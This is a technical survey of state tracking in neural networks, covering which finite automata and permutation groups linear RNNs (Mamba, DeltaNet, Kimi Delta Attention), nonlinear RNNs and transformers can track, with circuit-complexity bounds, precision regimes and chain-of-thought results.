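# Which automata linear recurrent networks can track, compared with nonlinear recurrent networks and transformers

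## State tracking, automata and the networks compared

State tracking means working out a system's current state from its starting state and the changes since then. A programmer does this when stepping through code in which variables swap values. The shell game is a simple example. A dealer puts a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups in pairs, and the player has to say where the ball ends up. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns this game into a test for language models, with variables in place of cups.

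How well a neural network plays the game over a long run of swaps depends a good deal on its architecture. Transformers, the usual architecture of large language models, compute the output at each position from all the input up to that point. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read the input in order and carry forward a state of fixed size. In a nonlinear RNN, such as the LSTM of 1997, the new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. In a linear RNN, the new state is a matrix times the old state, plus a vector. The matrix and vector may depend on the input but not on the old state.

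Large models now use linear RNNs because they train in parallel, as transformers do, and need only constant memory when they run. Kimi (2026), a developer of open models, built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 on a linear recurrent layer. That layer makes up most of the network, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The Qwen3.5 models alternate three linear layers with one ordinary attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026).

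The form of a linear recurrent network's update restricts which systems the network can track. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of these restrictions for systems in which every change has one definite outcome. They know much less about systems with random or hidden changes, where the network has to keep a probability for every possible state.

### Automata, groups and the word problem

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, a start state q₀ and a transition function δ that maps each state and input symbol to exactly one next state. Some of the states may be designated as accepting, and the DFA accepts a string if reading it from q₀ ends in one of those states. A regular language is the set of all strings that some DFA accepts. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a regular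 language. Its DFA has two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 moves it from one to the other. Deciding whether a string belongs to this language is the parity problem, the smallest interesting case of state tracking.

The shell game is a DFA too. Let L stand for swapping the left and middle cups, and R for swapping the middle and right cups. If only the ball matters, there are three states, one per position. If the order of all three cups matters, there are six. Suppose the cups are A, B and C, the ball sits under A, and the dealer plays L, R, L, R:

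| Symbol read | Cups, left to right | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C | 1 |
| L | B A C | 2 |
| R | B C A | 3 |
| L | C B A | 3 |
| R | C A B | 2 |

The six possible rearrangements of three objects form the group S₃. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element (here, leaving the cups alone) and an inverse for every element. The word problem for a group is to find the product of a sequence of its elements. In the table, the product of the word L R L R is the rearrangement that turns A B C into C A B. Playing R and then L gives the same result, but playing L and then R gives B C A. Because the order matters, a network that only counts how often each swap occurs will get at least one of these two-swap words wrong.

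A monoid is defined like a group, except that its elements need not have inverses. If the game had a third symbol, "reset", that put the ball under the left cup wherever it was before, no later move could undo it, because the old position would be lost. The maps from states to states that a DFA's input strings produce always form a finite monoid. Conversely, every finite monoid M gives a DFA whose states are the elements of M and whose input at each step multiplies the current state by another element. Tracking a DFA's state is therefore essentially the same problem as solving the word problem for a finite monoid, and researchers use the two formulations interchangeably.

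Permutations get most of the attention because many practical tasks contain them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a text that lists swaps among five balls and then asks where ball 5 ended up. Answering for every possible list requires solving the word problem for S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The paper also gives a fixed sequence of twelve chess moves that exchanges two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged, so anyone who can follow chess moves written as pairs of squares can also compose permutations. It allows that standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may be easier to follow. S₅ is the standard hard test for reasons from complexity theory.

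### One matrix for each symbol

There is a simple way to run any DFA by matrix multiplication. Number the states from 1 to N and write the current state as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of that state and 0 everywhere else. For each input symbol σ, build an N × N matrix A(σ) whose entry in row q′ and column q is 1 if σ sends state q to state q′, and 0 otherwise. Each column then holds exactly one 1. For the position of the ball the three matrices are:

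```
         0 1 0            1 0 0                1 1 1
A(L)  =  1 0 0    A(R) =  0 0 1    A(reset) =  0 0 0
         0 0 1            0 1 0                0 0 0
```

Multiplying the vector (1, 0, 0) by A(L), A(R), A(L) and A(R) in turn gives (0, 1, 0), which means the ball is in the middle, as in the table.

This multiplication is a linear RNN whose additive vector is zero and whose transition matrix depends on the input symbol. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal use it to prove that a single layer with unrestricted, input-dependent transition matrices can recognise any regular language. A special symbol at the beginning of the input sets the state vector to the DFA's start state, and a linear readout then identifies the state the DFA has reached.

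For permutations, the network's state can have far fewer entries than the DFA has states. If the same 3 × 3 matrices are applied to the vector (1, 2, 3) instead of a one-hot vector, the result stores the order of all three cups in three numbers. Similarly, S₅ needs only five numbers instead of the 120 a one-hot vector would need.

If one unrestricted layer can follow any DFA, the limits of real linear RNNs must come from restrictions on the transition matrix, the number of bits that store each value, or training. The reset matrix illustrates why designers restrict the transition matrix. It has norm √3, so it can stretch some vectors by that factor, while the two swap matrices preserve every vector's length. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that matrices with norm above one can make the recurrence unstable,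 and say that language models avoid them for this reason. For resets alone, a layer can avoid the problem by setting the transition matrix to zero and letting the additive input term write the new state.

### The update equations

A nonlinear RNN computes its state by

```
hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),    for example    hₜ = max(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, 0)
```

where xₜ is the input at step t and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The LSTM and the tanh network are of this type with other choices of f. Such networks can also follow any DFA in one layer, by constructions that go back to the 1950s.

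A linear RNN computes

```
Hₜ = A(xₜ) Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),    yₜ = dec(Hₜ, xₜ)
```

Here A(xₜ) is the transition matrix, B(xₜ) is the additive input term, and dec is a decoder that turns the state into the layer's output. The state H may be a vector or a matrix. A, B and dec can all be nonlinear functions of the input, and a full network stacks several such layers with feedforward networks between them. "Linear" refers only to the step from the old state to the new one. A layer is a nonlinear RNN only if this step is nonlinear. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal stress that applying a nonlinearity to the layer's output, as the linear RNN Mamba does, is not enough.

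Attention looks quite different at first. A transformer layer computes from each input a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ, all vectors, and outputs

```
oₜ = Σ wₜⱼ vⱼ    over all j ≤ t,    with wₜⱼ proportional to exp(qₜ·kⱼ)
```

and with weights that add up to one. Nothing passes from step to step within the layer. The network keeps every earlier key and value and consults them all again at each position, so its memory grows with the length of the input and its total computation with the square of the length. All positions can run at once. But the number of layers is fixed, and a transformer that reads a thousand swaps has to find their product in the same few rounds of mixing as one that reads ten, unless it writes out intermediate results.

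Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation, so that the output is the sum of (qₜ·kⱼ)vⱼ. The query now factors out of the sum. The layer can keep a single matrix Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ and read it with oₜ = Hₜᵀqₜ, and this is a linear RNN with a matrix state and the identity as its transition matrix. Its state is a plain sum, so without information about positions a single layer ends in the same state after L R as after R L. Later designs replaced the identity with something richer:

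| Layer | Transition matrix | Additive input term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | kₜvₜᵀ |
| Gated linear attention | Diag(αₜ) | kₜvₜᵀ |
| DeltaNet | I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ | βₜkₜvₜᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜkₜvₜᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) | βₜkₜvₜᵀ |

Diag(αₜ) is a diagonal matrix of gates, while in Gated DeltaNet αₜ is a single number. The keys in the three delta layers have length one. When βₜ = 1, DeltaNet replaces whatever the state held under the key kₜ with vₜ. Qwen3.5's linear layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, and Kimi K3 uses the layer in the last row of the table. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists several other recent language models that use one of these two layers.

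### Why designers accept a linear update

Linearity is useful in training because it allows steps to be computed in parallel. Applying the four swaps L, R, L, R one at a time takes four multiplications, each of which has to wait for the one before. But matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets in a product can go anywhere without changing the result. One processor can therefore compute A(R)A(L) for the first two swaps while another does the same for the last two, and one more multiplication combines the results. This takes two rounds of multiplication instead of four, and the finished matrix is then applied to the start vector.

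The additive input term fits into the same scheme. An update h → Ah + b is a pair (A, b), and doing update 1 and then update 2 is again a pair:

```
(A₂, b₂) • (A₁, b₁) = (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂)
```

This operation is also associative, so the parallel scan, an algorithm Guy Blelloch described in 1990, can use it to compute the states at all positions, not only the last. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the number of rounds for a sequence of length T as log₂ T, rounded up. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number at roughly 16 to 20 for the context lengths of current language models, which run from 64,000 to a million tokens.

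Linear RNNs can shorten the computation by combining updates, because two linear updates in a row make one linear update of the same size. Function composition is also associative for nonlinear RNNs, but two steps of a ReLU or tanh network generally make a function that no single step can express. After a thousand steps, the description of the combined function may be about as long as the computation it was meant to shorten.

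Even for linear RNNs, the scan takes more computation than a step-by-step run, because it multiplies matrices by matrices instead of multiplying a matrix by the state. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) compares the requirements for dense and diagonal matrices. ("State-space model" is another name for much of the linear RNN family.) Each product of dense N × N matrices takes on the order of N³ operations, compared with N for diagonal ones, and storing the matrices for a sequence of length T takes N²T numbers, compared with NT. With N = 1,024 and T = 2,048, a dense layer has to store about 2.1 billion matrix entries for a single training sequence, and a diagonal layer about 2.1 million.

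*Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) already noted that for large states the cubic cost of multiplying dense matrices can cancel the gain from running in parallel, and it used only diagonal matrices. Dense matrices are workable at small sizes. With 64-dimensional states, the dense model in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) trained faster with a scan than sequentially, and it clearly outperformed a diagonal model on regular languages.

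The restrictions on the transition matrix are therefore an engineering compromise, and newer models keep changing it. Terzić and colleagues multiply a matrix that has a single 1 in each column by a diagonal matrix. The product of two such matrices has the same form and takes only N operations to compute, and a single layer can still track any DFA with N states. The bottleneck was generating a new matrix for every input, and a Mamba-2 model with the same number of parameters ran more than forty times faster. The follow-up, *Flash PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026), uses each input to select one matrix from a learned dictionary, which brings the speed close to that of DeltaNet. This makes training harder, because selecting from a list has no useful gradient and the optimiser has to use an approximate one.

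### How many bits

What a network can compute depends on how precisely it stores numbers. For example, one linear RNN computes parity by adding up the 1s in the input, and its decoder then determines whether the total is odd. After 65,536 ones, the total needs 17 bits. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the count stops much earlier, at 2,048, because 2,049 has no exact representation and rounds back down. Grazzi and colleagues contrast this with a recurrence that keeps the state h unchanged on a 0 and replaces it with 1 − h on a 1. Its state is always 0 or 1, so it works for inputs of any length.

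The theoretical literature uses three main regimes:

- Under fixed precision, the number of bits per stored value stays constant however long the input is. The 1 − h recurrence fits here and the counter does not.
- Under log precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. That is enough to count the inputs or to point to a position among them. Theorists often grant it to transformers, since at fixed precision a transformer cannot even spread its attention evenly over a long input.
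- Under polynomial precision, the number of bits grows as a power of the length. A state that doubles at every step needs this much, because 2 to the power T takes T + 1 bits.

Real hardware has fixed precision, but the logarithmic and polynomial regimes are still useful. Logarithmic precision is useful because 32 bits is more than the logarithm of any practical input length. Polynomial precision is useful because a task that a network cannot do with polynomially many bits is also impossible for it with fewer. Rounding breaks associativity, so a scan and a step-by-step run of the same network may end in slightly different states. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal assume that the difference is negligible. In their impossibility proofs, Grazzi and colleagues compute the matrix products exactly and round afterwards. Some results on linear RNNs depend on these choices about precision and rounding.

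### Representable, learned, length-general

A network architecture can represent a solution if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on inputs of every length. The one-hot construction proves that such weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them, or that the weights training does find keep working on sequences longer than those in the training data. Working on longer sequences is called length generalisation, and it is usually what matters for state tracking, since a network can do well at a fixed length through a shortcut that never follows the state. A common test, which both Grazzi and colleagues and Carzaniga and colleagues use, is to train on sequences of up to 40 symbols and measure accuracy on lengths from 40 to 256.

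Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained networks on three groups with 60 elements each: A₅, the even permutations of five objects; A₄ × Z₅, in which order also matters but which breaks down into commutative pieces; and Z₆₀, addition modulo 60. For each sequence length they recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. One layer was enough for a nonlinear RNN and for a linear RNN with unrestricted, input-dependent matrices, on all three groups and at every length tested. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, on both A₅ and A₄ × Z₅. Theory predicts this for A₅ but not for A₄ × Z₅, where the paper leaves open whether these networks cannot represent a solution with a fixed number of layers or can represent one that training fails to find.

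A network that can represent a solution may still not learn it in training. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests trained networks on up to 64,000 state changes, at four levels of difficulty. Gated DeltaNet, with βₜ allowed to range up to 2, can represent a solution at every level, including the hardest, which contains S₅. When trained, the networks with recurrent layers generalised fully on the three easier levels but only to a limited extent on the hardest. The transformers did not learn the hardest level even at the training lengths.

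## How hard different automata are, and which ones transformers can track

The four levels of difficulty in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. They proved that every finite automaton can be broken into simple pieces, somewhat as every whole number can be broken into primes. Knowing which pieces an automaton needs helps a lot in predicting which networks can track it.

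### Breaking automata into pieces

The pieces form a cascade in which each machine reads the input and the current states of all the machines before it, but not the states of those after it. Algebraists call this construction a wreath product.

The game with three cups is a cascade of two counters. One counter records whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. The other holds a number j, which starts at 0 and counts modulo 3. R leaves j unchanged. L subtracts 1 from j if an even number of swaps came before it, and adds 1 if an odd number did. If the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from the left, a ball that started on the left is at position j after an even number of swaps, and at −j modulo 3 after an odd number. In L R L R, both Ls follow an even number of swaps, so j is −2, which is 1 modulo 3, and the ball is in the middle. A player can therefore find the ball with two rounds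 of counting, without following it from swap to swap.

Krohn and Rhodes proved that cascades need only two kinds of piece to simulate any finite automaton. One is the flip-flop, which stores the last value written to it. The other is the finite simple group, meaning a group that does not break down any further. The counters modulo a prime number are the commutative simple groups. All other simple groups are non-commutative, and the smallest of them is A₅. The 2026 paper sorts automata by the pieces they need, and pairs each level with a kind of assignment in a program:

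| Level | Pieces needed | Example in a program |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | switches that flip once and stay there | a constant: `let x = 4` |
| aperiodic | flip-flops | a reassignment: `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| soluble | flip-flops and counters modulo a prime | an increment: `x = x + 5` |
| general | also non-commutative simple groups | a swap: `(x, y) = (y, x)` |

Each level in the table contains the levels above it. An r-trivial automaton never returns to a state it has left. An aperiodic automaton may return, but if the input keeps repeating the same string, it eventually ends every repetition in the same state. Parity is not aperiodic, because its automaton alternates between two states for as long as the input is a run of 1s. A finite automaton can implement the increment only if the sum wraps around at a maximum, as it does in the paper's benchmark.

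The programming examples are only a guide to the levels. Swaps among three variables are soluble, as the two counters show, and so are swaps among four. A program needs the top level only when it can permute five or more items.

### Threshold circuits and Barrington's theorem

To say why the top level is harder, theorists use circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a whole family of circuits, one for each input length n. Two classes of problems matter here, and in both the size of the circuits may grow only as a power of n:

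- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however large n is. The gates may have any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT there are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of n.

The definitions usually also require that one small program can print the circuit for every n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that circuit families without such a program can "solve" even undecidable problems, so they are not a realistic model of computation.

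A circuit of two-input gates can compute a threshold gate's output in logarithmic depth, so TC⁰ lies inside NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

Every regular language is in NC¹, because a circuit can combine the effects of the symbols in about log₂ n rounds, as a parallel scan does. Soluble automata are also in TC⁰, because threshold circuits can count and find the most recent write to a flip-flop in constant depth. The number of machines in the cascade depends on the automaton and not on n, so the total depth stays constant.

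David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of every finite non-soluble group is complete for NC¹. This means that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into a word problem for that group. A constant-depth solution for S₅ would therefore give one for every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

The proof turns a circuit into a list of permutations. Suppose there is a word that multiplies out to the permutation σ if gate P outputs 1, and to the identity if P outputs 0. Suppose another word does the same for gate Q with the permutation τ. Now write the word for P, the word for Q, the inverse of the word for P and the inverse of the word for Q, one after another. If either gate outputs 0, everything cancels and the result is the identity. If both output 1, the result is

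```
σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹
```

which is called the commutator of σ and τ. As long as the commutator is not the identity, the long word computes P AND Q.

In S₅ this step can be repeated indefinitely. Let σ = (1 2 3 4 5), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on, with 5 going back to 1, and let τ = (1 3 5 4 2). Multiplied from left to right, their commutator is (1 3 2 5 4), which is also a cycle through all five objects and can serve as the σ of the next gate. A NOT gate doesn't lengthen the word, because it only requires multiplying by σ⁻¹, which can be merged into the word's last permutation. Each level of the circuit makes the word about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a word whose length is polynomial in n.

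The same construction fails in S₄ after three levels of AND. All commutators in S₄ are even permutations. Commutators of even permutations of four objects are either the identity or double swaps such as (1 2)(3 4). Double swaps commute with one another, so their commutators are the identity, and the word no longer carries any information. A group is soluble if repeatedly taking commutators reduces it to the identity in this way. Merrill and colleagues define this formally as a chain of subgroups from the identity up to the whole group, in which each subgroup is normal in the next and the quotient is commutative. A₅ has no such chain, because commutators of its elements generate all of A₅ again. S₅ contains A₅, so it has no such chain either. The word problem of S₄ is in TC⁰, so it could be complete for NC¹ only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal.

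### Where transformers fall

Which automata a transformer can track in a single pass depends on its numerical precision and on how theorists model its attention. They may use softmax, the ordinary attention formula, or averaging hard attention, an idealisation in which a position divides all its attention equally among the earlier positions with the highest score. In mixed precision, the number of bits is fixed everywhere except inside the attention sums.

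| Attention | Precision | Regular languages within reach | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | fixed | r-trivial, or up to aperiodic, depending on rounding | none |
| Softmax | mixed | all r-trivial and some aperiodic, but not the flip-flop | none |
| Softmax | log | at most the soluble ones | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Averaging hard | log | exactly the soluble ones | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for "at most" |

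The upper limit at log precision comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, in which Merrill and Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any log-precision transformer. This works because adding n numbers, multiplying them and dividing by a total each take constant depth, and the number of layers is fixed. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the limit to softmax attention with polynomial precision and to averaging hard attention with no rounding. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers that answer directly put them inside TC⁰.

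So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can compose permutations of five objects exactly in one pass at every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may still solve such problems easily when the input is short.

With averaging hard attention, we can say exactly how far a transformer gets below this limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark* builds a transformer for every soluble automaton by stacking a block of layers for each machine in the cascade. A flip-flop takes one layer, with an attention head that finds the latest write. A counter modulo p takes eight layers. Some heads count how often each value has occurred, and the other layers then look up the remainders of those counts at the matching positions in the text. To find 17 modulo 3, for example, a head attends to position 17, where earlier layers have stored that remainder. By the paper's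 formula, S₄ takes 32 layers because it breaks into four counters.

This half of the result requires idealised attention, because the heads must pick out one position among arbitrarily many, but it doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits. The other half, that such a transformer can track only soluble automata, holds only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Chiang had already found nearly the same boundary for transformers with averaging hard attention and suitably chosen position encodings. It is an open question whether transformers with softmax attention at log precision can also track every soluble automaton.

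Transformers lose most of this at fixed precision. Softmax can spread its weight over only a limited number of positions before the individual weights round to zero, so a head cannot even count. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, proved that such transformers, without position encodings, recognise exactly the r-trivial languages. All they can reliably detect about the past is whether something has happened before, and a single head can fail even at this. If the symbol a has occurred too many times, a head that searches for earlier a's gives each one so little weight that it detects none. A second layer can fix this by attending only to the a's at which the first head still detected an earlier one, because there are always few enough of these to keep their weights from rounding to zero.

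But the exact boundary depends on how the hardware rounds. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses softmax attention that adds its terms from left to right in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A new term can be too small to change the running total of the weights but still change the running total of the weighted values. This gives the head a kind of memory that Li and Cotterell's model rules out. These transformers can recognise some aperiodic languages that are not r-trivial, and all aperiodic languages if their layers can be wired together freely enough. They cannot compute parity, or count modulo any other number, at any depth or width. The proof does not cover transformers with position encodings.

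Mixed precision lies in between, and it seems to predict best what trained transformers do. Mixed-precision softmax transformers are equivalent to C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) characterizes the regular languages that C-RASP can express and gives an algorithm that decides whether any given automaton's language is one of them. The class includes brackets nested up to a fixed depth, which are not r-trivial because the automaton returns to its start state whenever all brackets are closed. It excludes the flip-flop, so these transformers cannot in general tell which of two values a program assigned last, although they can compare how often two things have happened.

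Yang and colleagues then trained small transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but fell quickly on the others. The researchers tried many network sizes and up to 1,000 random starts per language, and plotted the best successful run, so the failures are strong evidence, but the successes show only that some run finds a solution that generalises.

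Li and Cotterell report that transformers make errors on longer strings for every language outside the r-trivial class, and nested brackets would be one of those languages. This appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results. Different standards may explain part of the conflict, since Li and Cotterell required 100% accuracy, while Yang and colleagues accepted nearly the same accuracy as on the training lengths.

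### Shortcuts for bounded lengths

One reply to the claim that transformers cannot track state is that every real input has finite length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that every automaton has a "shortcut", a solution with far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. The layers act as the rounds of a parallel scan, so on the order of log T layers are enough for a sequence of length T. For soluble automata, the number of layers need not grow with T, but the feedforward networks have to become wider. A single layer can compute parity, for example. Its attention adds up the 1s, and the feedforward network looks up whether the total is odd, which takes more neurons the larger the total can be.

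Training can find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols, and reached more than 99% accuracy on all of them, including A₅ and S₅. These results were the best of 20 runs each, and training was unstable. The solutions also generalized poorly. Parity networks trained on sequences in which half the symbols were 1s lost accuracy when the share of 1s changed, apparently because the new totals had been rare in training. They also failed on longer sequences, while an LSTM kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

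The weights in the proof also depend on the length of the input, so it does not show that one network can handle all lengths. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer that repeats a block of layers can recognise any regular language with one fixed set of weights, if the number of repetitions grows with log n, where n is the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, or four more layers for each doubling of the length. Increasing the width instead of the depth is much less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of n. When they trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth needed also grew roughly with the logarithm of the length.

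Their construction uses averaging hard attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) achieves the same logarithmic depth with low-precision softmax attention and a width that also grows logarithmically. The bound from circuit theory is therefore hardly an obstacle to tracking S₅ for a model with 80 layers. It is harder to find the right weights by training.

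### Writing out the intermediate steps

The other reply is that a language model can write out intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, and read them back instead of answering in one pass. A model that writes the order of the cups after every swap has only one swap to apply at a time. The TC⁰ limit no longer applies, because it was proved for networks that do not read their own output. Each written token goes through all the layers again, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of tokens.

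How many written steps a transformer needs to recognise a regular language is only partly settled. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the input length n is enough for every regular language, assuming averaging hard attention, log precision and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also shows that n steps are enough, and gives the example of the word problem of S₅, which a fixed-depth transformer can solve only with written steps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

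A transformer that takes a number of steps proportional to log n stays inside L, which contains NC¹, so this bound alone does not rule out tracking S₅. But Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, under the same standard conjecture, a fixed-depth transformer needs more steps than that to recognise all regular languages. The number needed could still be anywhere from slightly more than log n to n.

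Writing down every state also gives up the parallelism that transformers were designed for. A thousand swaps would take a thousand sequential passes through the network, while a parallel scan needs ten rounds. But the solution can carry over to longer inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, and the networks kept perfect accuracy on parity sequences longer than any in training, as the LSTM did.

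## What diagonal and nonnegative transitions cannot track

Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that the linear recurrent network S4 and its successor Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, fall under the same TC⁰ limit as transformers. These networks carry a state from symbol to symbol, but this doesn't let them track permutations that the limit prevents transformers from tracking. Albert Gu and colleagues had argued in 2021 that a stack of linear layers can simulate any nonlinear RNN, but their argument needs infinitely many layers.

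S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrix changes with the input but is always diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the other entries.

### Why both designs stay inside TC⁰

Starting from zero, a linear recurrence unrolls into a sum:

```
hₜ = Σ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁ bⱼ    over all j ≤ t
```

A threshold circuit can compute each Aⱼ and bⱼ in constant depth, because each depends on only one position. It can also add the terms in constant depth. The only difficult part is the product of up to n matrices inside each term.

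In S4 this product is a power of one fixed matrix. Mereghetti and Palano showed in 2000 that threshold circuits can compute such powers in constant depth when the entries are integers. In Mamba the product splits into ordinary products of numbers, one for each diagonal entry, and Hesse showed in 2001 that these are in TC⁰ too. Merrill and colleagues extended both results to floating-point numbers at log precision by scaling the numbers to integers and then scaling the result back. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole network is in TC⁰, and neither S4 nor Mamba can solve the word problem for S₅ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

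The argument fails for unrestricted matrices, because a product of 5 × 5 permutation matrices is an instance of the S₅ word problem. It still holds for full matrices that all become diagonal in one shared basis, because the changes of basis between neighbouring factors cancel. Carzaniga and colleagues point out that a complex diagonal matrix can almost always replace a constant full one. So full matrices add power only if they change with the input and share no such basis.

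In the 2024 experiments on groups with 60 elements, the S4 network had the same trouble as Mamba with the two non-commutative groups. The transformer needed at least as many layers as either linear network, and often more. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the linear layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 no longer use diagonal matrices.

TC⁰ is only an upper limit, and diagonal networks with a fixed number of bits fall well short of it. How far they get depends on the multipliers they can use:

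| Multipliers, set by the input | Parity | Addition modulo 3 | Order of three cups (S₃) | Order of five cups (S₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | no | no | no | no |
| between −1 and 1 | one layer | no | no | no |
| complex | one layer | one layer | two layers | no |

"No" means that no number of layers is enough for inputs of every length. These results don't depend on any conjecture about circuits.

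### Parity with a single number

A state consisting of one number is enough to compute parity. The state starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 for every 1 in the input and by 1 for every 0. On the input 1 0 1 1, it goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final minus sign means that the number of 1s is odd.

Mamba can't do this because it computes its multipliers with an exponential function that only gives values between 0 and 1. Suppose that each 1 in the input changes the state from h to αh + b, with α at least 0 and less than 1. After t ones the state is

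```
hₜ = c + αᵗ (h₀ − c),    where c = b / (1 − α)
```

and it approaches c from one side. With α = 1/2, b = 1 and a start at 0, the states are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. In the common 16-bit format the state rounds to exactly 2 at the twelfth 1 and stays there. A decoder could look up the right answer for up to twelve 1s, but after that odd and even counts lead to the same state. If α = 1, the state is a running total, and it eventually outgrows the format.

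Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that stacking layers does not help. They fix only the number of bits after the binary point, so a running total never overflows in their model. But each layer normalises its output by dividing it by its overall size, and when the total is large, the result hardly changes from one step to the next. On a long run of 1s, the first layer's output therefore settles to a constant. The second layer then receives the same input at every step, so its output settles too, and the same happens in each later layer.

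S4 also fails, even though its multipliers may be negative or complex, because they are the same for a 0 as for a 1. A constant multiplier of −1 flips the sign of the state at every symbol, which shows whether the input has even length but not whether it has an even number of 1s. Sarrof and colleagues proved that constant multipliers, even complex ones, cannot compute parity if each one rotates the state by a rational number of degrees. After some number of steps W, all of these rotations are back at their starting angle. If the input repeats a block of one 1 and W − 1 zeros, the state at the end of each block behaves as if its multipliers were nonnegative, and it settles while the count of 1s keeps alternating between odd and even.

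Tracking parity thus requires multipliers that depend on the input and can be negative or complex. None of the models that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed in 2024 had both properties.

Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to matrices that are not diagonal. They proved that a linear RNN with finitely many layers and finite precision can compute parity at every length only if some transition matrix in some layer has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors that it does not turn. A diagonal matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, while a rotation that turns every vector in its plane has complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet's matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves every vector perpendicular to k unchanged. In the original DeltaNet, β is between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues are all real and nonnegative, and the model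 cannot compute parity either.

The theorem makes specific assumptions about precision. All stored values come from a finite set that does not grow with the input, and the state after k ones is

```
Hₖ = round( Σ round(Aⁱ B) + round(Aᵏ H₀) )    with i from 0 to k − 1
```

The powers of A are computed exactly, and rounding comes only afterwards. If all eigenvalues are nonnegative, each entry of AᵏH₀ is a sum of terms that grow, shrink or stay constant as k increases. One of these terms eventually dominates, so the rounded value stops changing. The same is true of the entries of AⁱB as i increases. The sum over i then either stops changing or grows until it reaches the largest value the format can hold.

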